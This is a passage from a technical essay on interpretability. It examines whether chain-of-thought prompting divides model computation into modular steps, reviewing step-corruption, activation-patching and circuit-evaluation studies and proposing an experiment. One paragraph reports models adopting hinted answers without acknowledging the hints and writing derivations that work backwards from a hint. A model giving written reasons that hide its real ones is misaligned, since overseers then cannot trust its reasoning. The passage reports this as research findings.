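Mistakes spread more often on harder problems and in the weaker model. GSM8K was the only set with altered numbers in the main experiment, so Jia and Mu also altered numbers in BBH's multi-step arithmetic problems, where Gemma went wrong 64.5% of the time. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of mistake. However, they measure difficulty by ranking four groups of problems, so their measure also reflects any other difference between the groups. Comparing subjects within MMLU is fairer because they all have the same format. Gemma's error rate there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

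Some of the BBH errors were scoring errors. Two people checked a sample of replies by hand, and in the randomly chosen part of that sample, the inserted mistake had spread in 0% of GSM8K replies, 15% of MMLU replies and 24% of BBH replies. The automatic labels had put the BBH figure at 44%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained specifically to reason, went wrong after 5.1% of the alterations on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH. Those rates are lower than Llama's on all three sets and lower than Gemma's on MMLU and BBH, even though its normal accuracy was below Gemma's on all three. So the dependence on written steps varies with training as well as task difficulty.

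Gemma's recovery on GSM8K might suggest that it didn't need the written steps. But the question was still in the prompt and the model could keep writing, so it had the chance to redo the step. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also altered one step and deleted the rest, but they measured the answer's score without letting the model write further steps. Their measure uses the margin $m$, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one, rescaled so that models are comparable:

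$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75. A score of 100 means the correct answer only ties with the best wrong one. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.7 and Gemma-2-9B scored 61.5, although both models usually recovered in Jia and Mu's test. The two studies used different prompts and alterations, but the most likely reason their results differ is that Jia and Mu let the models keep writing. Part of the drop probably comes from deleting steps rather than altering one, but that would still mean the answer depends on written work.

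The results were different on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems about made-up categories. Gemma solved 99% of them but scored −52.5, so its margin grew when the steps were altered. Ye and colleagues think that the model had already worked out the answer and that the written steps interfered. Alternatively, the wording of altered steps such as "No wumpus is a zumpus" may have been enough to push the model towards "false". DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 84.3 on the same problems, so some models still relied heavily on the chain.

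### Do a few steps carry most of the influence?

If each step passes its result to the next, some steps should matter more than others. Once the model has written B = 5, it should no longer need C = 3, and anything written after A = 6 should have little effect unless the model revises its work.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the answer's score after each reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved through temporary guesses before settling on a final answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The later steps didn't change the answer's probability. Stopping once the answer settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss in performance.

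Jia and Mu found that altering the chain a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% when the alteration came three-quarters of the way through. Ye and colleagues instead report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through and then declines, but their own step counts support this only loosely. Influence peaks in that range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task, and on the logic problems it peaks at the last step for two of the three models.

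The studies measure different things. If the model keeps writing, an early mistake can spread through many later steps, but if it has to answer at once, a late mistake may do more damage because it is closest to the result. There is good evidence that some steps matter much more than others, but not that steps stop mattering after a fixed point.

### Can the internal states replace the written steps?

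Later passes can read earlier states as well as text, so those states might contain the solution even when the text doesn't. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested this by copying the state at one token of a written solution into the last token of a direct prompt for the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of GSM8K problems with CoT prompting and 8.7% with direct prompting. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of these copied states led to the correct answer, including nearly all of the problems that the model got wrong with CoT prompting.

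That figure is weak evidence that the copied states contained the solutions, because the researchers had many chances to succeed on each problem. They tried every token of the solution at half of the model's layers, which would mean 3,200 attempts for a 200-token solution in a 32-layer model. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still led to the correct answer.

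After the patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer, which is barely better than with direct prompting and no patch. So the patches worked mostly by getting the model to write steps, much like the single features that He and colleagues used to start step-by-step reasoning. The best results came from states near the start of the solution. One position and layer in the first quarter was enough for 80% of the problems, provided the model had room to write.

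States from the last quarter contained a little more of the answer. Patches from that quarter that produced only an answer were right 15.3% of the time, compared with about 9% for the other quarters. But this experiment gives little reason to think that the internal states are enough without the text on problems of this kind.

### Answers that come before the reasons

For some tasks, the model seems to settle on an answer before it writes out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models choose whether to call an external tool. A linear probe predicted the choice with very high confidence before the model had written its decision, and in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction that encodes the choice reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the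 test. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice. Choosing whether to use a tool may take much less serial work than a sum with three dependent steps, so this doesn't conflict with Kudo and colleagues' results.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases in which a model's written reasons differ from its real ones. In one study it cites, models usually adopted an answer suggested in the prompt, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that seemed to lead to 4, but an analysis of its internal computation found that it had chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 by working backwards from the hint.

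Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the explanations flagged for omitting a hint counted as faithful under other tests. With a larger budget for generating reasoning, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could change the answer through the written steps even if those steps never mentioned it. Barez and colleagues accept that hint-based tests can overstate the problem but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

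Written steps can be misleading about the model's reasons and still be necessary for its later steps. In the trigonometry problem, the 0.8 may have helped the model produce the rest of its derivation even though the hint had already determined the final answer. Whether CoT prompting divides the work over time depends on whether later passes use the chain, not on whether the chain gives the model's true reasons.

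### Extra passes without written steps

Written steps give the model extra passes as well as useful text. Wei and colleagues gave a model the passes without the text by replacing the steps with a row of dots. This didn't help, but the model had no special training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites later work in which models learned to compute over "pause tokens", which have no content, and could then reason without writing a chain. Extra passes can therefore help without words if the model is trained to use them.

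Another design replaces the words with vectors. Instead of converting its final internal state into a token, the model feeds that state back in as the next input. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined a system of this type called CODI. They trained small transformers, by default with three layers and two heads per layer, to update a running value repeatedly:

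$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and the answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which is 16 modulo 50. The model trained on written steps but then had to answer after six vectors, with no text in between.

On these two-step problems, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value from the vectors. When they corrupted the second input, restoring the internal state at the start of the vector sequence brought back the correct answer in every case. The last input, 5 in the example, instead went straight to the position where the model produced its answer. So the network had divided the work over time without using text.

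With four or more steps, however, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, even when the problem had 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't change this. Liang and Pan attribute the result to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about the earlier value is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way, so the model can use a rough summary of the early steps. With a prime modulus, where no step loses information, accuracy dropped sharply, and on longer problems even the late intermediate values were no longer readable.

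These networks are tiny and trained for one task, so they can't show how a large model responds to a prompt. But they show that more passes don't guarantee one step per pass. Written steps may help partly because they force the model to commit to a particular result at each stage.

### Stages inside a direct answer

A model can also divide its work within a single pass. Kudo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Stolfo and colleagues, which found that models process the numbers and operations of an arithmetic question in lower layers, and attention layers then use the results to predict the answer. They also cite a study in which models given phrases such as "the mother of the singer of" a particular song identified the singer before the mother. Liang and Pan mention several other studies that attribute different roles to different layers when a model answers a multi-step question directly,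 but add that such reasoning can be brittle and that limited depth is a main cause of failure.

If a model already works in stages across different layers when it answers directly, finding separate stages under CoT prompting wouldn't show that the prompt created them. A separate stage can also involve more than one mechanism. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, which found that the model combined memorized approximate sums with features that calculate. Dutta and colleagues likewise found several parallel routes to the answer in Llama-2.

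### What it would mean for the components

Dividing the work over time could even make components less specialised by step. Within one pass, information only moves up through the layers, so a component can't use its own output as input. A model that does three additions in one pass, each using the previous result, therefore has to use different components for each. If it writes each result down, the same components can do all three additions in different passes.

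Suppose a model uses the same heads and neurons for every addition when it writes out the steps of a sum. Removing them might lower accuracy by 50 points on each of the three additions, so the specialisation index for each addition would be 0. When the model answers directly, each addition might have its own components and an index close to 1. Direct answering would then look more modular, even though CoT prompting had divided the task into cleaner steps.

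The result would change if the subtasks were adding and copying. If removing the shared set lowered accuracy by 50 points on the additions and 2 points on the copying passes, the index would be 48/52 = 0.92. A researcher must therefore decide in advance whether a module should correspond to a step or to an operation.

It is uncertain whether models reuse components in this way. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to do two sums, and it didn't reuse components, but it received the sums through different inputs. In written reasoning, the result of each sum follows an equals sign, which should make reuse easier.

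The steps can also be separable across passes even if the network's components are not. If someone changes a written 3 to a 5 and the model correctly uses the 5, the later step doesn't depend on how the earlier one produced its result. This could happen even if every attention head takes part in every addition. Jia and Mu's error rates don't quite test this independence, because they include any wrong answer, not just the one that follows from the altered step. Kudo and colleagues' patching experiment comes closer, because they counted only the answer that belonged to the other problem.

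Chen and colleagues took their measurements before any division of the work between written steps would have started, so their results can't confirm it or rule it out.

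## When does a circuit found by patching count as a module?

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. To find one, researchers usually patch or ablate each component, rank the components by their effects and keep the highest-ranked ones. Some components will always rank highest, so this procedure produces a circuit whether or not the computation is modular.

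Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as important if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If their effects were just normally distributed noise, six or seven heads would still count as important.

Another approach is to add connections until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living things from objects, selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85% on a version of the recovery ratio. Some circuit will always reach 85%, because the whole model scores 100%. The existence of such a circuit is therefore uninformative, but we can learn from its size and from what it does on other tasks.

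### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small almost always assigns a higher probability to Mary, the indirect object, than to John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others use that information to reduce attention to John, and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

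To run the circuit on its own, the team mean-ablated every other component they were studying, taking the averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. They scored each run by $F$, the logit difference between Mary and John averaged over many sentences. The full model $M$ scored 3.56. They judged the circuit $C$ by three criteria.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to score about as well as the model:

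$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score.

Completeness requires the two to stay similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, and either copy is enough. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful, but removing that copy breaks the circuit, while the model still works using the other. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model, then measuring the gap between their scores. They couldn't try every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, because there are about 67 million. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads with the same role, but when they searched for the worst subset, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87%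 of the model's original score.

Minimality requires every head $v$ to contribute something, at least once some set $K$ of other heads is gone:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$$

Every head changed the score by at least 1% of 3.56, which is a low threshold. The team also chose $K$ separately for each head to reveal its contribution.

Choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured a simpler circuit that was a poorer account of the model. The simpler circuit left out several kinds of heads, yet its score was only 0.1 from the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But its completeness gaps were much larger than the full circuit's when the team removed random subsets or whole groups of heads.

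These criteria test whether the list of heads is right, not whether the heads form a module. The circuit is also less compact than its reported size of 1.1% of the model suggests. Wang and colleagues count each head separately at each token position, and the circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads. They also left all the MLP layers in place. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

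One of their experiments does provide evidence of separability. They replaced the outputs of the heads that detect repetition with those heads' outputs on other sentences. If the replacement carried a different position for the repeated name, the score dropped at least 88% as much as when they altered the next group of heads directly. If it carried a different name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The later heads therefore depend mainly on the repeated name's position, and very little on any other information about it from the earlier heads.

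### Comparing circuits with random ones

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two come from programs compiled into a transformer's weights, so the true circuit was known in advance. Two come from very small transformers. Of these, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. The last two come from GPT-2 small. They are the indirect-object circuit and a "greater-than" circuit that completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

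The three strictest tests work as follows.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs, within 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should carry no information about the full model's score on the same input.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

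| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test found no significant violation. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss a real violation.

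The indirect-object circuit's failure on minimality doesn't contradict the earlier result. Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and allowed other heads to be missing, whereas Shi and colleagues tested single connections in the intact circuit. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from this circuit, and about 50% from the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

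A more lenient test compares the circuit with 100 random ones, built by adding random paths from the input to the output until they reach a chosen size. To pass, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, at the 5% significance level, which means beating 96 of the 100. All four discovered circuits beat much larger random circuits. The two from GPT-2 small beat random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, presumably because a random circuit that lacks one crucial connection can fail badly.

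This is good evidence that the circuits aren't arbitrary, but a diffuse computation could also pass a comparison with random sets of equal size, so the size of the advantage matters more than its statistical significance. Suppose 1,000 components all contribute to a task, with effects spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 units. The top 100 would almost certainly beat every random set of 100, but would account for only about 11% of the total effect, compared with 10% for a random set.

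The results of removing the circuit were less consistent. In all four cases, removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But with replacement values from altered prompts, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

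### How benchmarks score circuits

Researchers now compare circuit discovery methods on shared tasks. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, has a public test set for developing methods and a private one for ranking them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB, in which each method's score was the area under the curve of circuit faithfulness against circuit size. Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

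This score is a useful measure of localisation because it doesn't depend on one arbitrary threshold. If faithfulness rose in proportion to the share of connections included, the area would be 0.5. If it reached 0.9 with 5% of the connections and then rose steadily to 1, the area would be about 0.93. The score doesn't measure whether the same connections are also used for other tasks.

When two circuits are the same size, the more faithful one can also perform worse on new data. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports running discovery methods 30 times per task and comparing circuits from the same method. In one group of pairs where the more faithful circuit did worse on new data, it trailed the other by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

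One response is to use more tests. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits in six ways, including whether the search finds the same circuit again in new samples of data. *Query Circuits* (2025) follows the common practice of also testing the rest of the model, which should do badly if the circuit is necessary. But in its experiments, the rest of the model did badly whichever discovery method had produced the circuit, even though the circuits varied in quality. A poor score for the rest of the model is therefore weak evidence that a particular circuit is the right one.

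### Other components can take over

Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 small. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads started copying the name. Some of these backup heads behaved quite differently when the name movers were present. A researcher who relied on ablation alone could have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

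The team suspected that dropout was the cause, since a model trained with random parts switched off might learn to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top-ranked next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and recompute the later layers. In most cases the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

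The difference arose because a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Compensation on that scale can distort the specialisation index. Suppose a set of heads contributes 10 logits to its own subtask and 1 to another, which gives an index of 9/11 = 0.82. If backup restores 70% of the first loss and none of the second, the measured drops are 3 and 1, and the index falls to 0.5. If one prompt triggered more backup than the other, the index would differ between prompts even if the heads made the same contributions under both.

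Measuring direct effects avoids some of this compensation, but it misses most of the effect of early layers, which influence the output almost entirely through later ones. Measuring how later components change after each ablation can help identify the backup, which can then be ablated too. If a model has two copies of a module, its performance should collapse once both are removed, whereas in a diffuse computation each further removal should do a little more damage.

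### Several circuits can explain the same behaviour

Even a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

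They found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536. XOR can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", for example, and the same neurons can fit more than one such description.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four didn't reduce it further. This suggests that models trained on many tasks may have fewer equally good interpretations for each task.

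How far this applies to language models is uncertain. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the added noise, so it is a weak test of whether a circuit matches the model. Two of the 85 circuits might also share most of their neurons, in which case the module could be in the same place in both. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from large transformers, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

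When several circuits are equally faithful, a claim about modularity depends on whether they agree. If ten such circuits all separate subtraction from addition, it makes little difference which one is published. But if five of the ten mix the two operations, publishing only a circuit that separates them would be misleading.

### The method can change the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for the indirect-object circuit, using different ways to corrupt the prompt and measure the effect. They corrupted the second mention of the subject, either by replacing it with the other name or by adding random noise to its vector. When they replaced the name and measured logit difference, they detected three of the four heads that steer attention and one of the three name movers. When they added noise and measured probability, they detected two of the four and none of the name movers. When they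 corrupted the other two names instead, almost every combination of corruption and measure found all three name movers.

Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove information. Name movers normally give the correct name about 0.58 of their attention. After a replacement, they attend to the names in the usual way, with the roles switched. After noise, their attention splits, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer attention recovers all of the logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

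The choice of measure matters because some heads make the correct answer less likely. In the run with a replaced name, the correct name has a probability of 0.03, so patching such a head can't lower that probability by more than 0.03. The logit difference has no such floor, so it can reveal these heads.

How localised a computation appears also depends on the patching method. On prompts about facts, corruption with noise produced a peak in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL that was two to five times as high as the peak from corruption by replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak, so neither method always exaggerates localisation. Patching several neighbouring layers together usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. A comparison between CoT and direct prompting needs the same corruption method and measure in both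 conditions, and the result should hold under other choices of method and measure.

Small changes in wording can also affect how faithful a circuit is. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits on variants of the indirect-object task. With one discovery method and 5% of GPT-2's connections, a circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. The circuit hardly worked even on the sentences used to find it, but the drop shows the risk of assuming that a circuit found under one prompt describes the computation under another.

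### Patches that act through dormant paths

Replacing an intermediate result is the most direct test of separability, but it can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3$$

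The third unit alone produces the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 3 and a researcher wants to patch in the value 5. Patching the third unit gives $(3, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Now suppose the researcher instead patches along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves the third unit alone. Along that direction the two runs differ by $2/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(1, 1, 0)$:

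$$(3, 0, 3) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 3), \qquad y = 2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$$

The output is the same, although the patch didn't change the unit that normally carries the value. The difference in the first unit activated the second, which the network doesn't otherwise use.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They patched information about the order of the names and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. Patching all of one MLP layer had the wrong effect, a change of −8%. Yet a search for the single most effective direction in the same layer found one that removed 46.7%. When they kept only the part of that direction that can affect the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%, so most of the effect had depended on the disconnected part. A direction in the residual stream behaved much better, with 140.7% for the full direction and 127.5% after the same check.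 (A figure above 100% means that the average preference reversed.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden axes turns the supposedly illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. They argue that a real transformer is different because such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

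Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction is useful if it predicts and controls the output, even if the model normally uses another path. That defence is reasonable when the goal is control, but it is weaker for modularity, which depends on the parts the model actually uses. A successful swap from 3 to 5 should therefore also have to pass the check for disconnected directions.

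### The same heads can serve different tasks

A circuit can be faithful, compact and stable without being specialised. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the indirect-object task with a task in which the model names the colour of an object from a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads and carried out mostly the same process.

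Removing the shared heads would probably damage both tasks, so their specialisation index for either one would be low. They might still be specialised for an operation that both tasks need, such as picking one item from several and copying it. Testing this would require removing them and measuring performance on a third task that doesn't involve this operation. The evidence so far supports calling the indirect-object circuit localised and partly separable, but not a module for identifying indirect objects.

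Circuits for two tasks can also overlap because the tasks share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that symbolic and natural-language versions of a task used some of the same heads, but both versions ended in yes or no, so the shared heads might have combined the evidence or only produced the answer. Arithmetic steps have the same problem because addition and subtraction both end with a number. A prompt that asks the model to write a number without calculating it would be a useful control.

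The same work cites a study by Nainani and colleagues in which the model reused the original circuit, with extra connections, on a variant of the indirect-object prompt. It warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

### Many simple rules instead of one mechanism

Some computations have parts that can be understood individually but no compact mechanism that joins them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule and together raise the score of the right answer. One neuron in layer 30 is labelled for results between 4 and 6, and it raises the scores of 5, 05 and 005. The label is approximate, because the ten numbers whose scores the neuron raises most also include 948 and 891.

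As a toy example, suppose a model adds 3 and 6 using three neurons. One favours results from 5 to 10, another favours odd results, and the third favours multiples of 3. Only 9 satisfies all three. Without the third neuron, 5, 7 and 9 would tie. No single neuron performs the addition, and removing any one makes the answer less certain while the others still apply their rules.

This is a middle case between modular and diffuse computation. Each neuron has a narrow function that a person can describe, but that function relates to a pattern in the numbers rather than a step of the problem. A neuron that favours results from 4 to 6 could help with both 2 + 3 and 9 − 4. Localisation depends on how many such neurons the model needs. Separability is possible if the neurons read the intermediate result from the same place, because changing that result from 3 to 5 would then activate a different set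 of neurons.

### Telling modular and diffuse computation apart

The table is for cases where the researcher has named the subtasks in advance, such as subtraction and addition in the apple problem. Real results are likely to fall between the two middle columns. The last column lists possible causes of misleading results.

| Measurement | Modular computation | Diffuse computation | What can mislead |
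|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness as the circuit grows | Rises steeply, then levels off | Rises gradually | The type of corruption; patching several layers together |
| Completeness, with the same parts missing from circuit and model | Small gaps, even for the worst subset | Large gaps, because parts outside the circuit also contribute | A search that misses the worst subset |
| Damage from removing the circuit, compared with random sets of equal size | Much greater | Slightly greater | Backup behaviour; unsuitable replacement values |
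| Specialisation index, with correct inputs to each subtask | Near 1 | Near 0 | Uneven backup; different starting accuracy |
| Overlap between the circuits for different operations, beyond chance | Low | High | Components that only produce the answer |
| Replacing the intermediate result 3 with 5 | The answer changes from 9 to 11 | The answer becomes unreliable or stays at 9 | A dormant path; another copy of the original value |
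| Repeating the search with other prompts and corruptions | Finds the same division into parts | Finds a different division each time | Several equally good circuits; overfitting to one wording |

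## What experiment would show whether step-by-step prompting increases modularity?

The experiment has to run the same model on the same problems with and without step-by-step prompting, and measure localisation, specialisation and separability in each case. No published study appears to do all of this, so the design proposed below combines published methods.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They gave 32 simple word problems to the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each prompt began with one solved example, which showed its working in the chain-of-thought (CoT) condition and only the answer in the direct condition. They copied attention-head outputs from every token of the written reasoning into the direct run, and selected the heads that moved the direct run's output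 closest to the CoT run's. Then they set those heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy.

| Heads removed | CoT | Direct | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Selected heads | 0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Random heads | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

The selected heads matter for bare equations as well as for CoT, so they aren't specific to written reasoning. But Dura and colleagues removed them all at once and didn't establish what each one does, so the results can't show whether the parts are separate. The gap between 12.5% and 15.6% in the direct column is one problem out of 32. In the CoT condition, the heads were also removed at every token the model wrote, so errors could accumulate over the reply.

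### Models and problems

The models need open weights, because the experimenter has to edit activations, and they must be able to solve the same problems with and without step-by-step prompting. Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are good candidates. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has already examined how both models answer simple word problems directly. In Llama-3 8B, information about which operation to use reaches the final token at about layers 13 and 14. Information about the numbers arrives at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins at about layer 18.

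GSM8K is too hard for this purpose. CoT prompting raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy on it by 64.8 percentage points, so the model can't have solved more than about 35% of the problems without CoT. For their internal analysis, Cheng and colleagues wrote 3,600 problems with one or two steps, because models often fail longer ones in a single pass.

The main analysis should include only problems that the model solves under both prompts. Otherwise it would compare successful calculations with failed ones. Repeating each problem with different numbers would filter out lucky guesses. However, the results would apply only to problems easy enough for the model to answer directly, and CoT prompting helps most on harder ones.

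Two prompts can produce equal accuracy but different confidence, which can distort the specialisation index. Suppose that removing the addition components lowers the correct answer's lead by 5 logits on addition and 3 on subtraction, under either prompt. If the lead was 2 logits with direct prompting, both answers become wrong and the index is 0. If it was 4 logits with CoT prompting, only the addition answer becomes wrong and the index is 1, even though the damage inside the network is identical. An index based on lost logits would be (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.25 in both cases. Researchers should therefore calculate the index from both accuracy and lost logits, and repeat the accuracy version on problems where the two prompts give similar leads.

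### One template, three subtasks

The index needs several subtasks, and the apple problem can supply three of them if some of its events do nothing:

- **Addition:** the cafeteria has 3 apples, uses none and buys 6.
- **Subtraction:** it has 29 apples, uses 20 and buys none.
- **Copying:** it has 9 apples, uses none and buys none.

The answer is 9 for all three subtasks, so a component that merely helps the model write "9" will affect all of them and won't be mistaken for one that specializes in addition. The wording is also nearly the same. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a similar method with pictures in *Break It Down*. Their networks had to check whether one shape was inside another and whether the two touched, and in the test pictures only one of those checks decided the answer.

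These problems have only one calculation, so they can't show how a model handles two in a row. The swapping tests below therefore use the original problem, 23 − 20 + 6.

### The control prompts

All conditions use the same solved examples, with or without the working. The researcher always measures the pass straight after the words "The answer is", a phrase that Dura and colleagues used to line up their runs. This avoids comparing a colon with a question mark, as may have happened in the Pythia study.

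| Condition | Solved examples | Text before "The answer is" | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers only | None | Baseline for the others |
| CoT | With working | The model's own steps | The effect to be explained |
| CoT examples, immediate answer | With working | None | The altered prompt alone |
| Supplied steps | Answers only | Correct steps from the researcher | The steps, whoever writes them |
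| Shuffled steps | Answers only | The same words in random order | The right words and numbers being present |
| Filler | Answers only | A row of dots of equal length | Extra text and extra passes |

If one of the last four conditions differs from direct prompting as much as CoT does, the explanation in its row is enough to account for CoT's effect, but if the condition looks like direct prompting, that explanation fails. The direct prompt has as many solved examples as the CoT prompt, so seeing examples can't explain a difference between the two.

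For the addition problem, the supplied steps might read "It uses none, so it still has 3. Now add 3 and 6." The result is missing, so the model has to calculate it rather than copy it. The steps in the solved examples should follow the same pattern, so that the model's own steps usually do too. Fixing the text and letting the model generate only the measured token, as Kudo and colleagues did, prevents the model from compensating for the damage by writing more.

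The experiment should also measure the same addition in isolation, with the prompt "Add 3 and 6. The answer is". The addition then appears in three settings: alone, at the end of a written step and inside a direct answer. If the model's computation for the addition looks exactly the same in a written step as in isolation, the steps may only have turned a word problem into a sum.

### The procedure

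1. **Fix the plan.** Choose the subtasks, the main measure and the smallest difference worth detecting before seeing any results.
2. **Split the templates in half.** All versions of one template go into the same half, so that no wording appears in both.
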